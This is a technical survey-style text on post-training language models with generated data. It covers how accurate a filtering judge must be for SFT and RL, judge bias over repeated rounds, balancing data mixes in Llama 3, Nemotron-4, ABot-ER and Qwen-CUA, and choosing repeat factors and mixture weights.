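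Judging each pair twice and keeping only those with matching verdicts does little to help if the judge model picks winners at random. Two random verdicts agree half the time, and half of the pairs kept will have the wrong winner. This would have most affected Nvidia's harder comparisons, in which one model wrote every answer.

The 54% is one judge's score and is weak evidence about language-model judges in general. In Nvidia's comparison, GPT-4o scored 70.4% on the same category and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.6%. Both models are now old, but it is still worth testing a judge on pairs as close as the ones it will rank.

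### How accurate a judge has to be

Feng and colleagues gave an early theoretical answer. Let $p$ be the share of generated answers that are wrong, $\phi$ the chance that the judge keeps a right answer, and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. In a simplified problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, training on the kept answers succeeds when

$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and fails completely when $p$ is higher. The condition is equivalent to $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$, which means that the kept set must contain more right answers than wrong ones. With no filter, the limit is 50% wrong answers. A judge that keeps every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones raises the limit to 80%.

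In the eigenvalue experiment, the team simulated judges of different quality. Without a judge, a new model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 real ones. With a perfect judge, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator at a $p_*$ of about 0.65, when the judge let through roughly half of the wrong answers. The formula would have required a stricter judge, because the generator was wrong about 80% of the time. With only two labels, all errors point the same way, whereas wrong eigenvalues differ from one another and may partly cancel out.

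Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model can be worse at selecting training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on news summaries it had generated, and compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 as selectors. Each selector kept the summaries that were most predictable to it. Selecting with Llama 2 produced a model that wrote better summaries than the one that generated the data. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting with it worked about as well as choosing at random. Its probabilities were a poor guide to the quality of Llama 2's summaries.

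Reinforcement learning has a different threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in their model of RL with a pass-or-fail judge, the direction of learning depends only on

$$J=\phi-\psi$$

If the judge is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one, accuracy rises, and judging errors only slow the rise. If the judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer, $J$ is negative and accuracy collapses. In experiments with a 3B model on Python tasks, with random errors added to the rewards, accuracy also switched between rising and falling at $J = 0$.

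The two conditions can give different results for the same judge. Suppose a judge keeps 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. $J$ is 0.6, so RL should work. But if the generator is wrong 90% of the time, only 31% of the kept answers are right, and Feng's condition fails. SFT copies every kept answer, while RL compares answers to the same prompt and makes the lower-scoring ones less likely. If the generator is wrong only half the time, 80% of the answers the same judge keeps are right. Precision can therefore improve from round to round without any change to the judge, and fall again when the team moves to harder prompts.

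Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (*The Verifier is the Curriculum*, 2026) measured the effect of precision directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a fixed set of reference solutions and 1,300 generated solutions to programming problems, varying only the share of generated solutions that passed every test.

| Generated solutions that were correct | Gain on new problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
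| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain was close to proportional to precision, with no sudden drop at 50%. Even data that was only a quarter correct helped a little, probably because the model still learned from the correct answers and the reference solutions limited the harm from the wrong ones.

Rejecting good answers did much less harm than accepting bad ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem changed the result by only 0.03 points, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Accepting 25% false positives lowered the result by 1.58 points. Generating four times as many candidates added 1.62 points with the strict filter, but had no measurable effect with a filter that accepted partly working programs.

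Zhou and colleagues removed correct solutions evenly across problems, while Meta's strict code filter removed them mainly from hard prompts. This difference explains why their results seem to contradict each other. A filter can have low recall and still work if it keeps some answers to every kind of prompt.

Low recall may also do more harm in RL. When Zhou and colleagues compared two judges with the same $J$, the one that missed correct answers pushed the model away from solutions that had in fact passed. This conflicts with the prediction that $J$ alone determines how training goes. $J$ is also an average, so even when it is positive, RL can reinforce one type of wrong answer if the judge accepts that type more often than it accepts right answers.

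### Accuracy over several rounds

Zhou and colleagues also ran a multi-round experiment in which Qwen3-14B wrote complete video games. They ran each project in a game engine and kept only those that launched without errors. In each round, they added the games they had kept to 111 reference projects and retrained from the base model. On types of game the model had not trained on, the share that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9% and 42.2%.

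A weaker check, which only opened the project and ignored errors in its scripts, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, though only 73 of those would have launched properly. One round with this check left the model at 8.6%, with none of the first-round gain. Even the strict check tested only whether a game ran, not whether it matched its brief. By the third round, about 14% of candidates both launched and matched their brief, up from 5%.

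Random mistakes by a judge can average out over many examples, but a consistent bias does not. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a judge that accepts data close to its own estimate of the truth, $\theta_c$. For linear regression, let $d_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$. The team proved that

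$$d_k\le\rho^{2k}d_0+\text{sampling noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

If each round uses more data than the last, so that the noise fades, the model converges to $\theta_c$ regardless of the true value. A stricter judge speeds this up but doesn't change the endpoint. Early rounds can improve the model by shrinking the first model's random errors, but later rounds can undo some of that improvement as the judge's bias becomes the main source of error.

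The team saw similar behaviour in an image generator that began with 500 real handwritten digits. Each round kept the 10% of generated images that the judge found most realistic. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off, and after 40 rounds it nearly matched that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With judges trained on fewer images, quality levelled off earlier or declined. A language model with 135 million parameters also improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds of news summarisation, even though its judge could compare each summary with one written by a person.

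A good result after one or two rounds is weak evidence that a judge is safe to keep using, because its bias may be too small to notice at first. The bias could be a preference for long answers, for example, or a tendency to miss errors in one subject. To detect it, a team needs a second judge that did not select the training data, preferably one whose errors have different causes.

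## Adjusting the data mix to keep abilities in balance

A training set can consist entirely of good answers and still make the next model worse. If most of them are about code, the model may improve at code and decline at conversation. Developers therefore adjust the mix between rounds, usually in five steps:

1. Label each example by topic, difficulty and quality. Meta fine-tuned the 8B version of Llama 3 to label topics, both broad ones such as mathematical reasoning and narrow ones such as geometry and trigonometry.
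2. Test each ability separately, because an average can rise while one ability falls.
3. Find the cause of each weakness.
4. Revise the data, by changing the shares, correcting labels or adding new examples.
5. Retrain and repeat all the tests, including those for abilities that nobody intended to change.

With a fixed amount of training, a larger share for one ability always means a smaller share for others.

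### Llama 3's final mix

Meta published the makeup of Llama 3's final SFT mix, excluding safety data. The first column of figures below is Meta's, and the other two are calculations from the average lengths Meta reported.

| Type of data | Share of examples | Share of all tokens | Share of tokens in final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 60.5% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 16.5% | 20.6% |
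| Code | 14.89% | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| Exam-like questions | 8.14% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Long context | 0.11% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Some sources appear several times in this mix and others only in part, depending on their repeat factors. Meta chose a different balance for the preference data, where general English made up 82% of the comparisons and code only 7%.

Meta also balanced the data at the level of individual phrases. Too many answers were apologetic, so the team looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and adjusted the share of examples containing them.

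Other teams have little reason to copy these percentages, which suited one pre-trained model and the data Meta had. Meta did not publish the percentages from earlier rounds, which might have shown how it arrived at these.

### Why 0.1% of long-context data was enough

When Meta first tried SFT with only short examples, Llama 3 lost much of the ability to handle long texts that it had gained in pre-training. A data mix with about 0.1% synthetic long examples gave the best results across tasks with short and long texts.

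Meta does not explain why so little long-context data was enough, but there are two likely reasons. First, the last part of pre-training had already used about 800 billion tokens to extend the model's context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so SFT only had to preserve the ability. Second, the long-context examples averaged about 38,000 tokens each, 45 times the overall average, so they made up about 5% of the SFT tokens despite being only 0.11% of the examples. A skill that pre-training had not taught would probably need a larger share.

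DPO needed no long-context examples if the SFT model was already good at long-context tasks. Meta suspected this was because DPO ran for fewer steps than SFT.

### Counting examples or tokens

*ABot-ER* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter Alibaba model that answers questions about what a robot sees, plans the robot's actions and points to where it should act. In the sixth round of development, the ratio of question-answering to planning data was 75:25 by number of examples but about 30:70 by supervised tokens, which are the tokens the model learns to produce. The average planning example had about seven times as many supervised tokens because plans are long and many of the questions have one-letter answers.

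Which ratio better describes the influence on training depends on how the code averages the loss. Let $s_k$ be the share of examples that belong to category $k$, and $T_k$ their average number of supervised tokens. If the code averages the loss within each example first, and then across examples, the category's weight is simply $s_k$. If it averages over all tokens at once, the weight is

$$w_k=\frac{s_kT_k}{\sum_j s_jT_j}$$

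ABot-ER's developers averaged the loss within each example first, so 75:25 is the better description. With the other method, planning would have had about 70% of the weight on the same data. Other developers will therefore find it hard to reproduce a published mix unless they know how the shares were counted and the loss was averaged.

### Nemotron-4: training on code first

While working on Nemotron-4, Nvidia found that a model learning many tasks at once could not always do well on all of them. The problem was worst among coding tasks, where no adjustment of the sampling weights gave good results on every task. Nvidia therefore split SFT into two stages. The model trained for one epoch on 800,000 code examples, then for three epochs on 200,000 examples of general tasks. To limit forgetting, the second stage also included 2% of the first stage's code examples, or about 16,000.

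Preference training followed, with one run of DPO and three of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). RPO resembles DPO but also accounts for how much better the preferred answer scored. Each RPO run started from the model the previous run produced.

| After this stage | HumanEval (code) | MT-Bench (conversation) | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code SFT | 70.7 | 6.79 | 72.2 | 46.4 |
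| General SFT | 66.5 | 7.99 | 78.3 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 67.1 | 7.90 | 78.4 | 61.7 |
| First RPO run | 70.7 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Second RPO run | 68.3 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Third RPO run | 73.2 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 79.9 |

The base model scored 57.3 on HumanEval. Code SFT raised the score by 13.4 points, and general SFT then lowered it by 4.2 while greatly improving everything else. Preference training later more than made up the loss.

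HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the six scores correspond to 116, 109, 110, 116, 112 and 120 solved problems. The model solved seven fewer problems after general SFT, and some of these changes may be due to chance. Nvidia says RPO improves every measure, which is true of the three runs together, but the HumanEval score fell in the second run and the MT-Bench score fell in the third.

Nvidia reports that two stages produced better results than one on all its tasks, but it gives no scores for a single-stage run or for a second stage without the replayed code. The table shows that the sequence worked for this model, but not how much the order or the replay contributed.

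Training in stages tends to favour the data used last. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-32B to show certain traits, which weakened its general abilities. Further training on general data restored those abilities but weakened the traits. The researchers also tried mixing 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to general prompts into the trait data from the start, so that neither kind of data came last.

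### Finding the cause of a weakness

A low score can have a cause other than the data mix. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe an example from continued pre-training at Baidu. The model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The training code had left the end-of-text token out of the loss, so the model was not learning when to stop, and adding more reasoning data would not have fixed this. Restoring the token, with the data unchanged, raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the fall.

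Li and colleagues sorted test questions by four properties: the information supplied, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the form the answer had to take. They traced the BBH failures to the form of the answer.

The team used the same method to change the data when the model did badly at competition maths. Its failures were concentrated in questions that combined certain operations, such as counting while keeping track of constraints, so the team chose training examples that used the same combinations. After this change, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in each competition at least once in 128 attempts, up from 2 on AIME 2025 and none on AIME 2026.

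A model may fail a long agent task because of a single bad decision. *Motif 3* used a preliminary model to find the decisions that tended to go wrong in failed attempts, then generated similar situations with corrected actions. It mixed these with complete examples so that the final model also trained on whole tasks.

### ABot-ER's six rounds

*ABot-ER* revised its data six times in response to test results. Most of the examples came from public training sets and robot simulators. A language-model agent could propose new examples, but the answers had to come from the images or video, the simulator's records or trusted annotations. The team kept household plans in one simulator only if they reached the goal when replayed.

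ABot-ER's mistakes therefore influenced what the next version learned, but its answers did not become training text. So it is useful for studying how to balance abilities, but it provides weak evidence about what happens when a model repeatedly learns from its own outputs.

After each round, the team checked the data for missing examples, contradictory labels, and good examples that were too rare. Before the third round, for instance, only 14 of the planning examples were tied to actions that the simulated robot could take. No quota could have made up for so few examples, so the team added new plans that it had checked in simulators.

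The agent suggested causes and possible sources of data, but people set the quotas by hand. Programs then checked the quotas against fixed limits and built the dataset. In the sixth round, the question-answering examples had three parts:

- About 45% went in equal amounts to narrow skills, so that skills with a lot of available data did not dominate.
- About 15% guaranteed a minimum for each of nine benchmarks.
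- About 40% covered general knowledge.

The team set the amount of planning data separately and used each question-answering example at most four times. The guaranteed part of the data came from the benchmarks' own training sets, so the scores partly reflect practice on similar questions.

| Round | Spatial relations | Scenes | Events over time | Pointing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.26 | 46.45 | 51.64 | 35.25 | 33.07 |
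| 1 | 62.32 | 60.13 | 62.87 | 50.58 | 35.23 |
| 2 | 61.41 | 57.48 | 61.87 | 57.39 | 32.98 |
| 3 | 62.70 | 60.89 | 66.56 | 42.15 | 41.86 |
| 4 | 62.11 | 61.88 | 68.64 | 47.80 | 42.96 |
| 5 | 62.88 | 62.21 | 69.16 | 51.73 | 46.89 |
| 6 | 63.42 | 62.29 | 67.75 | 66.13 | 45.57 |
| Released model | 64.10 | 61.93 | 68.96 | 67.06 | 41.61 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the team changed the tests along the way and re-evaluated only the two most recent models each time. A contaminated test affected the planning score in round 3. The amount of data also varied, from about 71,000 examples in round 1 to 463,000 in rounds 3 and 4.

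Spatial reasoning gained 27 points in the first round and barely changed afterwards. Planning and pointing took longer to improve, and sometimes improving one made the other worse. The released model came from a separate two-stage run that used data from these rounds. It was about 1 point better than the round 6 model at pointing and 4 points worse at planning. One pass over the final data gave nearly the same average as a chain of six rounds, so the improved data accounted for much of the benefit.

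Even five separate scores can hide changes in individual benchmarks. Pointing rose by 14.4 points between rounds 5 and 6, but Where2Place, one of its two benchmarks, fell by 4.3. The other, VABench-P, must therefore have risen by about 33 points. Planning fell by only 1.3 points, although one of its three benchmarks rose by 8.7 and the other two fell by 8.0 and 4.7.

### Why a larger quota did not fix pointing

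In ABot-ER's first round, the share of pointing data depended only on how much the sources contained, and the model scored 50.58 on pointing. In the second round, the team set quotas that gave the two pointing benchmarks about 15% of the data by estimated token count, and the score rose to 57.39. The quotas may not explain the whole gain, because the second round also had four times as many examples and cleaner data.

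The results were also unstable, with the VABench-P score ranging from 8.58 to 53.75 across checkpoints in the second round. The team found contradictions in the format and meaning of the labels. Some labels had eight points with coordinates from 0 to 1000, while others had a single point with coordinates from 0 to 1. The test required eight points with coordinates from 0 to 1. Some labels marked the target itself, and others marked the end of a movement or the path of the robot's arm. In one failed test, all eight of the model's points had the correct format, but none was on the target.

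A simple model explains why a larger quota could not solve this. Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of the labels for a certain kind of question follow convention A, the rest follow convention B, and nothing in the prompt reveals which to use. SFT minimises

$$-\lambda\log p(A)-(1-\lambda)\log p(B)$$

which is lowest when $p(A)=\lambda$. At test time, the model gives its most probable answer, so it uses convention A if $\lambda$ is above one half and convention B otherwise. When $\lambda$ is close to one half, a slight change in the weights can switch nearly all the answers from one convention to the other. Doubling the quota for pointing doubles both kinds of label and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged.

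The team converted all coordinates to one scale, matched the labels to the format that each test required, and kept only labels that marked a verified target. VABench-P scores then stayed between 64.54 and 68.00 within a run. Two later runs on the released data varied by only 2.33 and 3.00 points. The team corrected format and meaning together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The model also learned to satisfy the format without using it fully. Each of the 300 archived answers to VABench-P repeats one location for all eight points.

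He, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar limit in *AutoSFT*, where an AI agent revised the training data for a 1.7B model to make it better at following instructions. The agent could make any change to the data, but for 32 rounds it only adjusted the proportions of different categories, and its best result came in round 9.

In another experiment, the researchers added four agents that examined the training data, the model's failures, the training curves and the history of earlier rounds. More than half of the changes then involved repairing examples or replacing their answers. The best IFEval score over 30 rounds was 67.10, compared with 60.60 for a single agent. The single agent's best score rose to 62.35 after 50 rounds. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of many on the same benchmark that guided the search. But the single agent still scored lower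 after 50 rounds, even though the extra rounds gave it more chances of a high score by luck.

### Setting shares automatically

Sampling in proportion to dataset size gives the most weight to whatever data is easiest to collect. *ACLArena* (2026), which studies agents that learn several tasks, found that giving every task an equal share instead made training more stable and reduced the loss faster. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) tested other rules, such as setting each subject's share by how much its data improved benchmark scores, or by how many distinct groups of similar examples the data contained.

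*FastMix* (2026) optimises the share of each kind of data by gradient descent. It found a mix of eight kinds of SFT data for a 7B maths model in 2.2 GPU hours, while two earlier methods took about 116 and 117. This makes it practical to search for a new mix in every round, but people still have to decide which abilities the search should improve and how much weight to give each one.

Other teams set the next mix based on the model's errors. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model whose developers sorted errors by type and, in each round, moved more of the data budget to the types that remained. A team can also keep each subject's share fixed and change which examples it uses. For the last phase of SFT in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers kept the existing balance between maths, code and everything else, but selected maths and code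 examples that addressed the model's errors. With 512,000 examples in total, the resulting model scored 1.5 points higher on average than with uniform sampling.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, give an explicit formula for the quotas. They trained driving models to avoid pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle, and divided the situations into four levels by how little time the car had to react. If the model fails in a fraction $m_r(b)$ of the tests at level $b$ after round $r$, that level's share of new data in the next round is

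$$q_{r+1}(b)=\frac{\max\{m_r(b),\epsilon\}}{\sum_{b'}\max\{m_r(b'),\epsilon\}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ guarantees some data for levels the model has already mastered. For example, if the failure rates are 80%, 40%, 20% and 0% and $\epsilon$ is 5%, the shares are about 55%, 28%, 14% and 3%.

Over five rounds, the collision-free rate in tests rose from 0.261 to 0.579 for one model and from 0.390 to 0.765 for another. Each round also included driving data from the original task, some examples from earlier rounds, and control scenes without pedestrians. When Luo and colleagues left out the control scenes, the collision-free rate rose to 0.944, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. With the control scenes, unnecessary braking never exceeded 1.3%. A team that adds data to strengthen one behaviour therefore also needs to train and test the model on cases where that behaviour would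 be wrong.

### How Qwen-CUA refreshes its data

Alibaba adjusts the SFT data and the RL tasks separately for its computer-use agent, *Qwen-CUA*. For SFT, the team identifies which training tasks the current model still fails and which applications it handles badly. The team then uses updated teacher models to produce new demonstrations of the failed tasks, and collects more data for the weak applications. It also adds recordings of people doing real work on their computers, and filters the result for quality.

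Scores improved over successive versions, but the developers caution against treating this as a controlled comparison. The teachers, the SFT mix, the range of applications and the RL tasks all changed between versions.

For RL, the new SFT model attempts each candidate task eight times. The developers keep the tasks it solves one to seven times, because a task contributes nothing to the update if all attempts receive the same reward.

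The eight attempts give only a rough idea of a task's difficulty. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of keeping it is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

The chance that a task passes the filter is over 99% if the model solves it 50% of the time, but only 34% if the model solves it 5% of the time and 8% if it solves it 1% of the time. The filter therefore drops many hard tasks that the model could occasionally solve. During RL, the developers use 16 attempts per task, which would produce at least one success 56% of the time on a task with a 5% success rate. Dropping such a task saves computing time but loses some chances to learn. The developers repeat the selection before each RL run, so a task can return once the model has improved.

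Luo and colleagues give the most data to the situations where their driving model fails most often, while Qwen-CUA's developers remove RL tasks that the model never solves. The driving model can learn even from situations in which it always fails, because a rule-based program supplies the correct behaviour. In RL, the model has to find a successful solution itself, so tasks it never solves need demonstrations first.

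## Deciding how much to repeat high-quality sources

Llama 3's final SFT mix repeats some high-quality sources and uses only part of others. Meta published neither the repeat factors nor the rule for choosing which sources to repeat, so other teams have to work out their own. A repeat factor changes both a source's share of training and how often the model sees the same text. A team can get either effect without the other, so the two need separate attention.

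### What a repeat factor changes

If source $i$ contains $n_i$ examples and has repeat factor $e_i$, its share of the training examples is

$$s_i=\frac{e_i n_i}{\sum_j e_j n_j}$$

Take a pool of 1,000,000 examples, of which 50,000 come from a favoured source.

| Factor for the favoured source | Factor for the rest | Share of the favoured source | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1,000,000 |
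| 4 | 1 | 17.4% | 1,150,000 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 29.6% | 675,000 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 17.4% | 287,500 |

The last row has the same mix as the second because shares depend only on the ratio between the factors. In the last row, the model never sees an example twice, but it gets only a quarter as much training as in the second. Running the whole set for four epochs also leaves the mix unchanged, since it multiplies every factor by four.

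Giving the favoured source a large share of the mix requires repeating it far more than everything else. To reach 50%, its repetition factor must be 19 times that of the other data. If the team also limits every example to four uses, it must discard almost 80% of the other data.

Most methods for choosing a mix recommend shares, and the repeat factors then follow from the length of the run. With $B$ examples in total,

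$$e_i=\frac{s_i B}{n_i}$$

Suppose a search recommends drawing 30% of the training mix from a favoured source that has 50,000 examples. A trial run of 100,000 examples needs 30,000 from that source, so nothing repeats. A full run of 800,000 needs 240,000, which takes 4.8 passes through the source. The trial run therefore can't show how much harm the repetition will do.

*LinMix* (2026), which deals with pre-training, describes a safeguard in which the developer limits each source's weight to $\kappa$ times its natural share. This allows at most $\kappa B/n$ passes over any source, where $n$ is the size of the whole pool. Choosing $\kappa=n/B$ rules out repetition, but it is a strict limit. In the 800,000-example run above, $\kappa$ would be 1.25 and the favoured source could rise only from 5% to 6.25%.

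### Choosing the weights

Many teams still choose the data mix by judgement. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) notes that equal weights, weights proportional to size and hand-made recipes remain common because they are simple and need little compute, although small changes in the mix can cause large swings in accuracy.

*ABot-ER*, which sets its quotas by hand, tightens its limit of four uses per question-answering example by counting all variants of one scene or episode against a shared budget. Without this rule, a team could use five rewordings of an example four times each, and the model would train on nearly the same example twenty times without exceeding the limit. This matters for generated data because close variants are easy to make.

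**Small shifts.** A more systematic approach is to change one mixture weight at a time. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Apple's version. Starting from a set of mixture weights, the team raised or lowered one component's weight slightly, trained a model, and measured the change on a set of benchmarks. Apple reports that it found the best mix and identified components it could drop by running many such experiments, but it doesn't give scores or the number of runs.

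Testing every component in both directions takes two training runs per component, plus one for the starting point. The method can only detect effects larger than the noise in the scores, which Apple says fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Shifting one weight at a time can also miss interactions, such as when two sources teach the same thing.

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, get more out of each run by fitting a curve. They train once on equal amounts of each kind of data, then change one kind at a time to a third, a half, twice and three times its original amount. For three kinds of data that makes 13 small runs. They then fit the held-out loss on each kind as

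$$L_i\approx C_i\big(N_i+k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training tokens and $N_i$ is the number of kind $i$. The term with $k_i$ represents the contribution of the other data, since a model also learns something about following instructions from maths examples. Each extra token of one kind reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the best mix rarely uses only one source.

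The researchers compared this with 21 mixes from a grid search, using budgets of 5 to 200 million tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, averaged 0.66% higher than that of the best grid mix. The best weights changed with the budget, so a team that doubles its data between rounds can't assume the old mix is still best.

The benchmark gains were less impressive. With Tulu 3, an open collection of SFT data, the new weights raised the average score from 50.1 to 50.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 61.1 to 63.8 for the 70B model and from 64.4 to 68.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. But the 70B model reached 63.6 when each kind of data had an equal number of tokens, and Qwen reached 68.5 when each kind had an equal number of examples. About half of the original collection was maths, and most of the improvement on the two larger models seems to come from reducing that share.

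RegMix, a pre-training method, uses small proxy models to test a broad sample of mixes instead of shifts around one mix. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reports that RegMix's developers trained 512 models of one million parameters, each on a billion tokens from a random mix of 17 kinds of text. They then fitted a regression that predicts the result from the mix, and used it to look for a better mix. The same approach takes much more compute for SFT, which needs a pre-trained model, because no useful one-million-parameter models exist.

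In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 0.5B model 512 times on Tulu 3 data, using 100,000 examples each time. They recorded the mix, the benchmark scores, and the data pool's predictability, reasoning complexity and writing quality. They then fitted a second model to these records to estimate how much increasing each kind of data would help, given the pool's properties. They used it to score 100,000 possible mixes, averaged the best 100, and trained a 7B model on 800,000 examples in the resulting proportions.

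If compute is proportional to parameters times examples, the 512 small runs together used between four and five times as much compute as the final one. The 7B model scored 62.28 on the tests used in the search, compared with 60.02 for equal weights. Coding rose by 10.8 points and safety by 7.5, while the other four categories fell slightly. On tests not used in the search, it scored 47.98 and equal weights scored 49.55. None of the seven tuned mixes in the comparison beat equal weights on those tests.

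This method may still be useful in repeated rounds. The data pool changes every round, which puts a regression on the mix alone out of date. But Tang and colleagues reused their 512 runs to choose proportions of code and maths for a new set of long reasoning examples. A 4B model from a later Qwen series averaged 66.66 with those proportions and 63.80 with equal weights. If this transfer holds up, one large search could serve several rounds.

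**Learned weights.** *FastMix*, whose low search cost came up earlier, trains one proxy model and adjusts the weights during the run. It relies on the fact that giving a source a larger share has the same effect on the average loss as drawing equally from all sources and multiplying that source's loss by a weight. Weights are easy to adjust by gradient descent. After a training step, the weight of source $i$ rises if

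$$\nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla L_i>0$$

which means that a step that reduces the loss on source $i$ also reduces the loss on the validation data.

The resulting 7B model averaged 65.4, and the next best method reached 59.9. The comparison slightly favors the higher-scoring method. Even the smallest suitable proxy model had about 1.5 billion parameters, so the researchers had enough compute for only 64 runs for each of the two main competing methods, one of which normally uses 512.

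The researchers' advice from industrial work at Tencent is at least as useful as the benchmark result. A mathematical penalty for concentrating on a few sources worked poorly on real data, so they recommend a hard limit on repetition, for example three times a source's original size. They distrust mixes found with models below 0.5B, because the results were noisy and small models did best on different mixes from large ones. They also could not get the method to work directly on scores such as accuracy. It needs a loss, usually measured on a set of good answers that somebody has to choose.

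None of these results justifies an elaborate search for the best weights when there are only a few sources. Equal weights require no computation, and weights found by a search should outperform them on tests that the search did not use.

### What repetition costs

The usual limit of about four passes comes from pre-training. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a few passes over the same text reduced the loss almost as much as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes fell sharply. Later developers have gone beyond four. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites Phi-4, which gained from up to 12 passes over synthetic data, and OLMo 3, which limited repetition to between four and seven passes. These numbers show when repetition stops helping, which may be well before it does harm.

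SFT can tolerate far more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze et al., 2026) fine-tuned three pre-trained models on long worked solutions written by other models. Every run in the table below had 51,200 updates with one example each, so runs with more passes over the data used fewer distinct examples. The scores are average accuracy on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

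| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo3-7B on 400 examples 128 times scored 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the test, than training it on 51,200 examples once. Part of the reason is that repetition taught the models to finish their answers. Models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, while those trained for 32 passes finished about 89%. A model that starts a round from the previous round's weights can already finish its answers, so it would probably gain less from repetition.

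The gains stopped at about the point where the models had memorised the data. Qwen3-4B predicted 96.1% of the training tokens correctly after eight passes and 99.9% after 16, and by then its accuracy on new problems was already falling. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using this percentage to decide when to stop. In a mixed dataset, it makes sense to measure it separately for each source, because a small source that is repeated many times can be fully memorised long before the average approaches 100%.

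Held-out loss was a poor guide here, since it rose while accuracy improved. Repetition also did not cause extra forgetting. Many passes over 200 examples lowered MMLU scores less than the same number of updates on fresh examples.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found much greater harm from repetition. In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on customer-support data lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 0.78 to 0.73 after two epochs and to 0.34 after eight. Training only adapters, a small number of added weights, did not prevent the decline. IFEval scores fell to some degree in about half of the combinations of model and task, but changed little for data-extraction tasks, where they were already low.

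The models' scores on their training tasks stayed high during the extra epochs, so a team that tested only those tasks would have missed the damage. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the held-out loss, but four epochs were still too many.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because their setups differed. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and used examples from several subjects, including precise instruction following. The support experiment trained on one narrow task, and its eight-epoch run made four times as many updates as its two-epoch run, so its result combines the effects of repetition and longer training. Repeating a source within a broad mix falls somewhere between these two cases, because other examples separate the repetitions.

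The closest evidence on that case comes from reweighting the Tulu 3 collection. Li and colleagues gave more weight to precise instruction following, ran out of examples and repeated them. IFEval scores then fell from 54.5 to 48.2 on the 8B Llama model and from 65.3 to 51.2 on the 70B. They suspect overfitting to the repeated examples, which may be right, but they did not test it separately, and the same procedure raised the score from 57.7 to 61.3 on Qwen2.5-32B. On the 70B model, held-out loss on precise instruction following improved even though the IFEval score fell.

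A cleaner experiment would hold the share constant by training one model on 50,000 examples four times each and another on 200,000 different examples from the same source. The second set may not exist for human-written data, but a generator can usually produce it by writing new answers to the same prompts or to new ones. Li and colleagues propose generating fresh data for this reason. This takes compute and judging time, and new answers from the same generator will share many of its patterns, but the model at least cannot memorise them word for word.

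Whether fresh examples are worth generating depends on the teacher model. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions written by other models and tested the effect of quadrupling the number of updates. With an 8B teacher, the best result rose from 55.0% to 66.6% of problems solved in at least one attempt. With a 0.6B teacher, it fell from 54.0% to 49.5%.

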